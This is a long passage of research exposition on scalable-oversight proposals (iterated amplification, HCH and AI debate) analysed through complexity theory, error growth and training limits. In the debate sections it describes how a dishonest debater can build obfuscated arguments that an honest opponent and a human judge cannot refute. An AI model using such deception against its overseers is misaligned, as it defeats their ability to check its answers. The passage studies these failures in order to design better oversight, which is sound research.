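*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* considers a human, H, who can solve only problems in P but can ask a model, M, questions during training. A training method accesses a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which every optimal M answers every instance correctly. In amplification, an optimal M gives exactly the answers that H would give with M's help.

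The definition puts no limit on computation, so M may need exponential time for each answer. H may also be unable to check the answers, and trusts them only because H knows that M is optimal.

The PSPACE proof uses a chain of questions to determine how a program that needs only a polynomial amount of memory will end. H receives a question listing everything in the program's memory, works out what the memory will contain one step later, and asks M how the program will end from there. An optimal M gives the answer H would reach by working out one more step and asking M again. Each question is short enough for H to read, and H works out only one step per question.

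The tree here has a branching factor of 1, so it is a single line of people who each do almost nothing. But the line can be 2^100 (about 10^30) people long, because a program with 100 bits of memory can pass through that many memory states before it has to stop or repeat itself.

### The EXP construction

A program that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially large memory, which wouldn't fit in a question. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* avoids this problem by limiting each question to one small fact. It represents the program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a long tape of cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, its state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, its next state and whether the head moves one cell left or right.

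H's strategy covers these questions:

- **Does the machine accept its input?** H calculates a number of steps by which the machine must have halted, then asks M for its state at that step.
- **What are the state and the symbol under the head at step i?** H asks M for the state and symbol at step i − 1, and for the symbols on either side of the head. H then applies the machine's rule once.
- **What symbol is j cells from the head at step i?** H asks for the state and symbol at step i − 1 to work out which way the head moved. Unless the machine has just rewritten the cell, H then asks what the same cell contained at step i − 1.

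At step 0 the machine hasn't started, so H can answer without help. The strategy works because a step's number is much shorter than the computation leading up to it. Step 2^100 takes only 31 digits to write down, so H can ask about it in a short question.

This is a very wasteful way to run a program. For a machine that halts after 1,000 steps, the explicit tree has at least 2^1000 leaves. Most of its questions are repeats, since there are only about 2 million combinations of a step and a cell the head could reach. Someone who wrote down the answers would have to work out each one only once, but running the machine for 1,000 steps would be even faster.

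The depth of the tree is a more serious obstacle than its width. In the first round of training, H can teach M only about step 0. In the second round, H can use those answers to teach M about step 1, and each later round adds one more step. A machine that runs for 2^100 steps would therefore need about 10^30 rounds. At a million rounds per second, that would take 40 million billion years. The theorem doesn't include this training time because it describes only an M that is already optimal.

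Splitting the question better can remove the exponential depth for PSPACE. H can ask M what the memory will contain halfway through the computation, then ask what it will contain at the end if the computation continues from there. Each question splits the same way, so 2^100 steps need only 100 levels of halving. A hundred rounds would be enough if M could learn each level perfectly, but M would have to give correct answers for up to 2^100 possible starting states, and H could supply examples for only a tiny fraction of them.

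No such improvement is likely to work for all of EXP. A computer can evaluate a tree of polynomial depth in polynomial memory, so trees of that depth can solve only problems in PSPACE. If EXP is larger than PSPACE, as most experts expect, some problems in EXP need deeper trees whatever strategy H uses. If each round adds one level, those problems would take more than polynomially many rounds.

Hubinger's post also shows that if questions and answers can include pointers to text of any length, an arrangement known as strong HCH, then amplification accesses R, the class of all problems that a program can decide in finite time. R includes problems far harder than those in EXP, so accessing a class doesn't imply that anyone could solve its problems in practice.

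### Can anyone build the ideal model?

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* turned the theorems into an objection:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At their ideal endpoints, HCH and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build a machine that has reached one of these endpoints.
4. Existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about the endpoints, so they don't establish that the models developers actually train would be safe.

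Another reader replied that an ordinary laptop can solve problems outside P if they are small or it has enough time, but the objector had meant "in practice". Someone else pointed out that the argument assumes P doesn't contain PSPACE, which nobody has proved. The later EXP result doesn't need that assumption, because EXP is known to be larger than P.

Shah thought the objection took the complexity classes too literally. In Shah's reading, P stands for whatever a person can do unaided, and PSPACE for what the person can do with the method's help. The first premise then means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. Shah also denied that people can solve everything in P. Multiplying numbers is in P, but Shah couldn't multiply a trillion of them together. Shah could, however, solve any logic puzzle of a certain type with fewer than ten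 conditions, even though the general problem is thought to be outside P. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas people run out of time and memory at some particular size.

The objector was still inclined to accept that "AI can only give you a polynomial speedup over humans". Shah replied that real models won't be optimal, but that it is useful to know what would happen if they were. Shah trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if somebody has proved that an idealised version eventually finds the best policy, even though the real version may not.

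Hubinger agreed that arguments about the endpoint don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't think this was bad news for the proposals, since it just means researchers need guarantees that also hold away from the endpoint.

The objection is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts, but a less convincing reason to expect small gains, because a polynomial speedup can be enormous. For n = 1,000, cutting the work from n^10 steps to n² reduces the total from 10^30 steps to a million. One commenter imagined an AI that has to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine design, a task for which people have no good specialised program. The AI invents a new method of solving the equations and runs it. People hadn't found the right program, even though the task never required exponential work.

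The hardness results also concern the worst case. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) restate the sceptical argument using the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computing device. If the thesis is right, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.) They think that when a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature.

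On this view, a trained model could save an exponential amount of work on natural instances without solving the general problem. The saving would come from a pattern in the instances, and amplification would be one possible way to find it. This fits Saunders's string search, where learned estimates reduced the average work but not the worst case.

Some of the hardness conjectures may also be wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for a standard problem about satisfying many small logical conditions takes exponential time in the worst case. If the results hold up, they will weaken the sceptics' case only slightly, because an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is faster than exponential but still needs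 about 10^30 steps when n is 10,000.

### The same gap in research on debate

In debate, a related proposal that Irving, Christiano and Amodei made in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Research on debate ran into the same difference between ideal and practical models, and has produced more precise results about what remains possible when computing is limited. A judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both models play optimally, but debate reaches only NP if the judge has to check a solution without relying on optimal play.

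Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest model in the 2018 proposal may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, while the dishonest one may need far fewer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it appeared in debate experiments.

In Barnes's example, a number x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into ten intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false but can't tell which, because finding out would mean factoring x. If the honest debater picks an interval anyway, the dishonest debater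 divides it into ten smaller intervals and the problem repeats.

Amplification can fail on the same question. H could work out whether x is prime from correct answers about the ten intervals, but those answers are much harder to get than the original one. A model can therefore do worse with a valid decomposition than with none.

### Debates that both sides can afford

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The simplest version uses cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of the debaters. One debater writes out every step of a computation. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, even if the computation has a million steps.

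Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher asking whether caffeine helps college students learn. One model searches for studies, discards the flawed ones, runs the statistics and records the reason for each decision. Suppose it discards a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, people look at that study alone, and the first model wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

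The guarantee requires more human judgements when those judgements are uncertain. If a small change in the probabilities of individual judgements can change the probability of the final answer by up to K times as much, the protocol needs on the order of K² human judgements. For some computations, K is as large as the number of steps, so the protocol saves no human judgements.

The method covers problems for which a person with enough patience could check a complete argument of polynomial length. This includes problems in NP if a debater can find the solution. It doesn't cover exponentially long arguments, which allowed the 2018 result to reach PSPACE. The method saves human time, but a model still has to write out the whole argument.

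*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate method meant to avoid writing everything out. The prover splits a claim into q subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and says which. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

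This means the estimator no longer has to find a false subclaim hidden among many true ones. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides another error in the same way at the next level, the estimate there will be off by about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, so hiding a flaw earns it very little.

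However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting every part of them. An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion still holds if a few of its parts are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's fragility with a number ρ. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, as in the argument about prime numbers, a single error is enough to overturn it and ρ equals q.

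The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of this condition that caused an error in the main theorem. The prover must also be able to answer every subquestion in the decomposition it uses, and the full tree must be polynomial in size. Under these conditions, the protocol gives a polynomial improvement over going through the whole argument. The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims each claim splits into. This factor is about 10^18 for twenty subclaims, so the guarantee is practical only if each claim splits into a few subclaims.

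### A matching limit on the savings

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems and proves how much it can save. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, wins immediately if he shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

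Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least about a one in four chance of picking one of them at random. If she says that only 50 do, the protocol rejects her argument as too fragile, because one error would reverse the majority and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it.

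With d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d repetitions are enough to catch it reliably, and a little more for near certainty. Checking the whole tree would take q^d judgements. For q = 99, ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob needs about 1,000 repetitions instead of 9.5 billion judgements.

The work still grows exponentially with depth. For the same work, a search whose work grows as 4^d reaches about 3.3 times as deep as one whose work grows as 99^d. This is the same kind of saving as in the pruned string search example, where the same work reached strings 3.8 times as long. Li and colleagues call it a polynomial speedup, because in the usual setting the depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

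They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to be reliable, even if the judge can see the whole tree and has an honest helper. This is the strongest formal support for the sceptical view, but the proof assumes that every leaf of the tree is a different question, and repeated questions can greatly reduce the work. It also treats human judgement as a black box, with no known connection between the answers to different questions. A trained model could do better if those answers follow a rule it can learn, though nothing in the theorem suggests that they do.

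Other 2026 results save human effort without reducing the models' work by a similar amount. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a computation made of a million basic logical operations, about 23 bits are enough. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that real models could take part.

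Debate also needs at least one honest model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single model that doesn't have to be honest. One of its protocols covers computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. Guan and colleagues made this more efficient by restoring the model to an earlier saved state between questions, so that it can't fit its answers to what it has already said. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human, the checker typically made about 76 queries, even for a computation that used the classifier 67 million times, but the model being checked still had to do the whole computation.

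These protocols mostly assume that a capable model already exists. An honest Alice, for example, must be able to solve every subproblem she presents, and producing a model with that ability is the main purpose of iterated amplification. Lechner and colleagues argue that research on debate has largely ignored this step, and that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. They studied debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. In some of their examples, competing debaters never learn to give correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn to after a fixed number of mistakes. Learning can also be very sensitive to the judge's errors. In some cases where debaters would learn after ten mistakes with a perfect judge, a hundred wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes to roughly a thousand.

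## What an exponential speedup would require

Unlike the debate protocols, iterated amplification has to pay for every round of training. The earlier estimate of 8 million calls for twenty rounds is one case of a general formula. Producing the training data costs about

d × m × (k + 1) × s,

where d is the number of rounds, m is the number of questions in each round, k is the number of subquestions, and s is the computation in one call. Learning from the data roughly doubles the total. For an exponential speedup, each of the four quantities can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, n, and the model's answers must still be right after the last round.

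### Depth and repeated questions

A tree of depth d normally takes d rounds. H could work through several levels at once, as in the game example, but j levels take about k^j calls for every training question, which is more than polynomial if j grows faster than the logarithm of n. The depth therefore has to be polynomial in n, which rules out Hubinger's construction for EXP, whose tree is exponentially deep.

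A tree of reasonable depth can still contain too many different questions. Whether it does is easiest to see by comparing two problems.

In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. H can find the 50th number by asking for the 49th and the 48th, and each of those questions splits in the same way. The explicit tree has 12.6 billion leaves but only 50 different questions. Someone who stores and reuses each answer needs 48 additions, so dynamic programming gives an exponential speedup here without any machine learning.

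The other problem, called TQBF (true quantified Boolean formulas), is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula uses "for every" and "there is" to make a claim about variables that can each be true or false. For example, "for every x there is a y that differs from x" is true, because y can be the opposite of x. But "there is a y that differs from every x" is false, because no single y differs from both values. TQBF is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

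H can split a formula by asking whether it holds when the first variable is true and whether it holds when that variable is false. Both answers must be yes if the formula says "for every" value of the variable, but one yes is enough if it says "there is" a value. A formula with 30 variables takes only 30 rounds, but its tree has 2^30 (about 1.1 billion) leaves. Each leaf gives the variables a different combination of values, so a notebook helps little unless many of the partly filled-in formulas simplify to the same formula.

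A notebook could not cover all formulas either. A standard encoding of a formula with 30 variables and up to 30 clauses uses 1,800 bits, which allows 2^1800 descriptions. X would have to learn rules that apply to formulas it has never seen. For example, suppose a formula is made of clauses joined by "and", and one of its "there is" variables never appears with a "not" in front of it. Making that variable true can't turn a true formula false, so H needs to ask only one of the two subquestions.

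Each use of this rule removes one branching. As with the binary strings, X's rules would have to settle a larger share of the variables as the formulas got longer. Some families of formulas have enough structure for this. Whether all formulas do is essentially the question of whether PSPACE problems are easy.

### A network that can give the answers

X must also be large enough to store its rules. Theorists use Boolean circuits to study what a network of a given size can do. These circuits are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn input bits into an answer. A call to a neural network is a series of arithmetic operations on numbers stored as bits, so a circuit not much larger than the network can compute the same output. A problem has polynomial-size circuits if, for every n, some circuit with polynomially many gates correctly answers all questions of length n. P/poly is the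 class of such problems. A problem belongs to it if the circuits exist, even if nobody can find them.

Most conceivable problems have no such circuits. An arbitrary rule that assigns yes or no to every 100-bit question takes 2^100 bits to write down, or about 10^30 bits. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters stores only about 10^13 bits. Unlike an arbitrary rule, TQBF can be defined in a few lines, so this count doesn't show that it lacks small circuits. The evidence against small circuits for TQBF is indirect and comes from the surprising consequences they would have.

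The best-known result of this kind is the Karp–Lipton theorem, which concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If NP problems had small circuits, then for any true claim of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test", one small circuit could find a suitable y for each x. The claim would then be equivalent to "there is a circuit that, for every x, produces a y that passes the test", which puts "there is" before "for every". Repeating this swap would reduce any formula with a fixed number of switches between "for every" and "there is" to a formula with only one. Most experts doubt that this is possible.

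Small circuits for PSPACE would have an even stranger consequence. Trevisan and Vadhan's *Pseudorandomness and Average-Case Complexity via Uniform Reductions* uses a tool called an instance checker, which exists for TQBF. The checker is a fast randomised program that takes a question and a circuit that supposedly solves the problem. If the circuit is right, the checker gives the correct answer. If the circuit is wrong, the checker gives a wrong answer with probability at most one in four, and otherwise answers correctly or reports a failure.

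Some board games have a huge number of possible positions but always end within a few hundred moves. If a small circuit could evaluate every position in such a game, someone could prove that White wins by handing over the circuit. A sceptic could then check the circuit without searching the game. Every problem in PSPACE would have short proofs of this kind, which would put PSPACE in the class MA. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues call such proofs "publishable" and connect small circuits for EXP with the same collapse to MA.

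This makes it very unlikely that any polynomial-size X is right about every formula, but it doesn't rule out a network that handles most of the formulas people care about.

The number of layers matters as well as the size. Christiano and colleagues used a transformer for X, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Given a longer question, it does more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence. Theorists have shown that fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can simulate such a network if it stores numbers with modest precision. It follows, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that no single transformer of this kind can decide quantified formulas of every length in one pass, however it is trained.

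Developers can avoid the limit by adding layers as problems grow, or by letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The speedup can still be exponential if the number of written steps is polynomial. But the model then no longer answers in one quick call, and it saves no time if it has to write out the whole tree.

### Training that finds the network

A suitable network may exist without any feasible way to find it. Wang and colleagues' theorems on easy-to-hard data show that choosing better examples can sometimes solve this problem, but cryptography suggests that no method can feasibly find the network in some cases.

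In RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it quickly requires a private key. Suppose developers want X to decrypt messages encrypted with one particular public key. H can split the task one bit at a time, as in the search for binary strings. At the leaves, H encrypts a candidate message and compares the result with the encrypted message. For a 2,048-bit message, the tree has a feasible depth of 2,048 levels but has 2^2048 leaves.

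A small network could decrypt RSA messages in one call, because the private key is only a few thousand bits long and decrypting with it is fast. Anyone can generate unlimited correct training examples by making up messages and encrypting them. But if training on those examples produced the network, anyone could use the same procedure to break the encryption. Starting with easier cases, such as messages with only ten unknown bits, doesn't change this, because an attacker could start with them too. If RSA is secure, no feasible training method, including iterated amplification, can produce this network.

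RSA is only assumed to be secure, and a large quantum computer would break it. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, noted that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026. He had heard that AI companies were starting to investigate whether their newest models could break important cryptographic systems.

The cryptography example is also hard to learn by design, unlike protein folding or transit planning. Cryptographers build their systems so that examples reveal nothing about the key.

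### Errors that multiply

So far, we have assumed that X learns each level perfectly. Let e(d) be the probability that X gives a wrong answer to a question d levels above the leaves, and let δ be the probability that distillation introduces a new error. If H makes no mistakes, the amplified answer can be wrong only if at least one of the k subanswers is wrong, which happens with probability at most k·e(d). The worst-case bound for the next level is therefore

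e(d + 1) = k·e(d) + δ.

If k = 3 and e(0) = δ = 0.001, the bound rises to 0.4% after one round, then 1.3%, 4%, 12% and 36%. After six rounds it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

More careful training would have to reduce e(0) and δ to about 2 × 10^-11 to keep the bound below 10% for twenty rounds. Just confirming such a low error rate would take tens of billions of test questions, more than the 3.5 billion leaves in the explicit tree.

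Actual errors may grow more slowly than the bound, because a wrong subanswer doesn't always change the conclusion. The fragility number ρ from research on debate measures this effect and can replace k in the formula. If H takes a majority of 99 answers and ρ is 4, the bound still grows exponentially, but by about fourfold per round instead of 99-fold.

Voting can stop the error from growing if the models' errors are independent. Suppose H puts each subquestion to three models and accepts the majority answer. If each model is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability about 3e². With k = 3, the formula becomes e(d + 1) = 9·e(d)² + δ. Starting from 0.001, the error settles at about 0.00101. Each question then takes nine calls instead of three.

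Real errors are seldom this independent. Voting removes random slips, but it won't help if X has learned a false rule about some type of formula. X will apply the rule every time H asks, so three copies of X will give the same wrong answer. Separately trained models may share the mistake if they learned from the same data.

On long mechanical tasks, many errors do seem to be random slips. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes tests that gave language models explicit instructions for tasks such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy fell with task length as it would if small random errors were accumulating, which suggests that the models' reasoning hadn't broken down.

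### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made each move a separate subtask. In each call, the language model GPT-4.1 mini received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

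The model made a mistake in roughly one step in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of making every move correctly without correction is about 10^-456. The system therefore sampled answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the wrong one wins a step with probability about ((1 − p)/p)^v, where v is the required lead. For p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

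Some errors were correlated. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. For steps where this isn't enough, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes.

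The experiment is good evidence that errors need not ruin a very long computation, but it doesn't show an exponential speedup, because the system still had to carry out every step. With s steps, the required lead in votes grows in proportion to log s, and total compute in proportion to s log s. Going from 20 to 40 disks would raise the lead only from three votes to five, but would multiply the number of steps by about a million. No model learned from the run either, so solving the puzzle again would take as much compute as before.

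A full solution to the Tower of Hanoi is exponentially long, so no method could write it out quickly. But there is a shortcut for finding a single move. If you write the move's number in binary, the position of the last 1 shows which disk to move. For example, 600,000 is divisible by 64 but not by 128, so move 600,000 uses the seventh-smallest disk. A model that knows this rule can answer without working through the previous 599,999 moves. Iterated amplification needs to find shortcuts like this, and voting alone doesn't produce them.

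### Random questions in place of hard ones

For some mathematical problems, even the errors that X makes every time can be corrected. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. To split the problem, H can take each number in the top row, delete its row and column, ask X for the permanent of the remaining 19 × 19 table, and multiply the result by that number. The permanent of the full table is the sum of these 20 results.

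Suppose X always gets some table A wrong. H can pick a random table R of the same size and ask X for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + 21R, using remainders after division by a large prime. Each of these tables, taken alone, is completely random, so it doesn't matter that X is wrong about A. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most 20. Its values at 21 points determine the polynomial, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A.

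If X is wrong about one random table in 1,000, the chance that any of the 21 answers is wrong is at most 2.1%. Taking the majority result from fifteen different choices of R brings the chance of error below one in a billion. This uses 315 calls for each subquestion instead of one, but errors no longer build up from round to round. The training set is also easy to choose, since X only has to do well on random tables.

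This technique is a random self-reduction, and it depends on the algebra of the problem. Nobody knows how to turn a question about a transit system into random questions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Rewording the question may help, but it comes with no such guarantee.

### A rigorous version of the training loop

The closest mathematical counterpart to iterated amplification comes from research on whether computers need randomness. Impagliazzo and Wigderson, in *Randomness vs. time*, introduced the argument in 1998, and Trevisan and Vadhan later simplified and extended it. Its central step makes two assumptions about a yes-or-no problem:

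- A fast procedure can answer any question of length n if it has access to correct answers to questions of length n − 1. This corresponds to H's decomposition.
- A randomised learner can ask for the answer to any question of length n. In time t(n), and with probability at least 2/3, it produces a circuit that is right about every question of that length. This corresponds to distillation.

A randomised algorithm can then solve the problem in time t(n)^c, for some constant c, without anyone supplying the answers. If the learner takes polynomial time, so does the algorithm.

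The algorithm starts with a small table of answers to queries of length 1 and then builds a circuit for each length in turn. To build the circuit for length n, it runs the learner. Whenever the learner makes a query, the algorithm splits it into queries of length n − 1, answers those with the previous circuit, and combines the results. The learner then outputs a circuit for length n, which replaces the previous one.

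A learner that runs for t(n) steps can't write down a circuit with more than t(n) gates, so the circuits don't grow exponentially. Suppose t(n) = n³ and each question splits into two. For n = 100, the learner asks at most a million questions per length, and answering each one takes two calls to a circuit with at most a million gates. Over 100 lengths, the total is at most 2 × 10^14 operations, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) leaves in the tree. For n = 30, the same bound is about 44 billion operations, more than the tree's 1.1 billion leaves.

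The learner may fail up to a third of the time, but voting works here because the failures come from the learner's own random choices, so separate runs fail independently. The algorithm can run the learner a couple of hundred times at each length and take the majority vote of the resulting circuits. If most of the runs succeed, the majority answer is correct on every question.

But the learner must work at every length, because one bad circuit would spoil the answers at every later length. The learner can be much weaker if the problem has the right structure. *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds* (Chen, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) used a learner whose circuits were right only slightly more than half the time. The algorithm repaired each new circuit using correct examples from the circuit for the previous length.

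This theorem supports part of the ambitious view. Under its assumptions, repeated rounds replace an exponential tree with polynomial work, including the work of training. But nobody has such a learner for a problem as hard as TQBF. Impagliazzo and Wigderson used the argument in a proof by contradiction. They showed that if a fast program behaved differently on certain pseudorandom numbers than on truly random ones, it would provide a learner, and the learner would lead to a fast algorithm for problems assumed to have none. They concluded that if EXP contains problems with no fast randomised algorithm, then deterministic programs can replace fast randomised ones in less than exponential time, on almost all inputs and for infinitely many input sizes.

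The learner assumption is as strong as the conclusion, because if a fast randomised algorithm for the problem exists, a learner can write it out as a circuit without asking any questions. So for problems that split in this way, efficient learning is possible exactly when an efficient randomised algorithm exists. Repeated rounds may find a fast algorithm that nobody knew, but only if the problem has one.

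For some problems, handling typical questions is no easier than handling every question, so sceptics can't always dismiss the theorem on the grounds that X needs to handle only typical ones. Trevisan and Vadhan constructed a problem as hard as any in PSPACE that has both the decomposition and a method of correcting errors like the one for permanents. They did this by turning quantified formulas into polynomials. For example, "for every" becomes multiplication, since a product of 0s and 1s is 1 only if every factor is 1. With the error-correction method, a model that was right about nearly all random instances of this problem could be made right about every instance, so if the problem is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on random instances.

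Natural problems usually lack this property. Their typical cases may be much easier than their worst ones, but there is then no general guarantee that errors will stay small.

*Self-Improvement for Circuit-Analysis Problems* (Williams, 2023) proves another result in which each stage builds on the last. The problem is to find an input that makes a circuit output 1. This result, too, assumes a fast algorithm that nobody has found. The algorithm would solve the problem for circuits so large that trying every input takes little longer than reading the circuit. Each stage turns the previous stage's algorithm into a large circuit and applies the assumed algorithm to it. In the simplest case, the work for a small circuit with 60 inputs falls from about 2^60 steps to 2^30, then 2^20, then 2^15.

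### Which conjectures are still open

Several of these limits depend on unproved conjectures, and AI systems settled some famous conjectures in autumn 2026. P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post from 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he still believes P and NP are different and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson noted that OpenAI's October release also left open whether randomness ever gives more than a polynomial speedup, and whether NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and EXP, has polynomial-size circuits. A proof that PSPACE lacks such circuits would have settled the NEXP question, so it is still a conjecture that TQBF has no small circuits.

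The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the problem 3-SAT, is false. On 28 October, Fortnow reported that OpenAI had found an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps. That is still far from polynomial, and the algorithm gives no new results for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

In November, Anthropic proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. A network limited to those two operations would therefore have to become infeasibly large to compute exact permanents as the tables grow. But neural networks and ordinary computers can also compare numbers and manipulate their bits. Fortnow points out that the theorem doesn't extend to ordinary circuits, which may be much more powerful.

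| Condition for an exponential speedup | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The depth grows only polynomially | The tree has exponentially many levels | Hubinger's construction for EXP |
| Subquestions repeat or follow a rule that X can learn | Most subquestions are different and have too little in common | TQBF, if PSPACE problems are as hard as most experts expect |
| A feasible network can give the answers | Every circuit for the problem is too large, or the network has too few layers | A fixed-depth transformer deciding formulas of every length in one pass |
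| Training finds the network from a feasible number of examples | The examples don't reveal the rule | Decrypting RSA messages without the private key |
| Errors stay small over all the rounds | Copies of X make the same mistakes, so voting can't remove them | With k = 3 and 0.1% new errors per round, the bound passes 1 after six rounds |

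## Tests on small algorithmic tasks

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles that short programs can solve. Because they could compute the right answers, they could check whether training led X to those answers when no outside result corrected it.

### The 2018 experiments

Each question comes with a context, such as a list of definitions or the edges of a graph. X reads the whole context, but H can only learn single facts from it by asking primitive questions, such as whether an edge runs from one vertex to another. The software always answers these correctly. A hard-coded program for each task acted as H.

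| Task | Question | How H splits it | Consultations of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Find where half the repeats take it, then apply the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier ones? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
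| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0??1??? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given vertex? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one vertex to another? | Find the first vertex on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

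Shortest path is more complicated than its table row shows. Early in training, X can't yet predict which vertex comes first, so H collects two suggestions. One comes from X, and the other is either a second answer from X or a random neighbour of the starting point. H rejects any suggestion that isn't a neighbour, and if both are, it keeps the one that X estimates is closer. X then trains on the suggestions H keeps, which improves its later ones.

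Problem size, usually the number of items or vertices, ranged from 8 to 64. Training started at size 8, and the size increased whenever X could predict at least 85% of the amplified answers. Half the contexts had the current maximum size, and the others ranged down to 8. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network by supervised learning on correct answers.

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown", taking slightly more training steps than supervised learning. It used twice as much computing per question, but this didn't make the runs longer because a second machine generated the training answers in parallel. The 6,000 to 24,000 consultations could replace tens of millions of correct answers because H′ only had to learn how to split questions. For example, the rule for halving the number of repeats is the same for every shuffle.

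For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy at each depth. H can work out the result of applying a permutation two or three times from single facts, so the amplified system soon got these right, and X then learned them. Results for four to seven applications depend on X's answers for two and three, and so on up to 32 to 63 applications at the fifth level. X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. At each new level, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. Accuracy also dropped each time the problems got bigger, then recovered. With only five levels, errors had few chances to compound.

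### Small trees and direct methods

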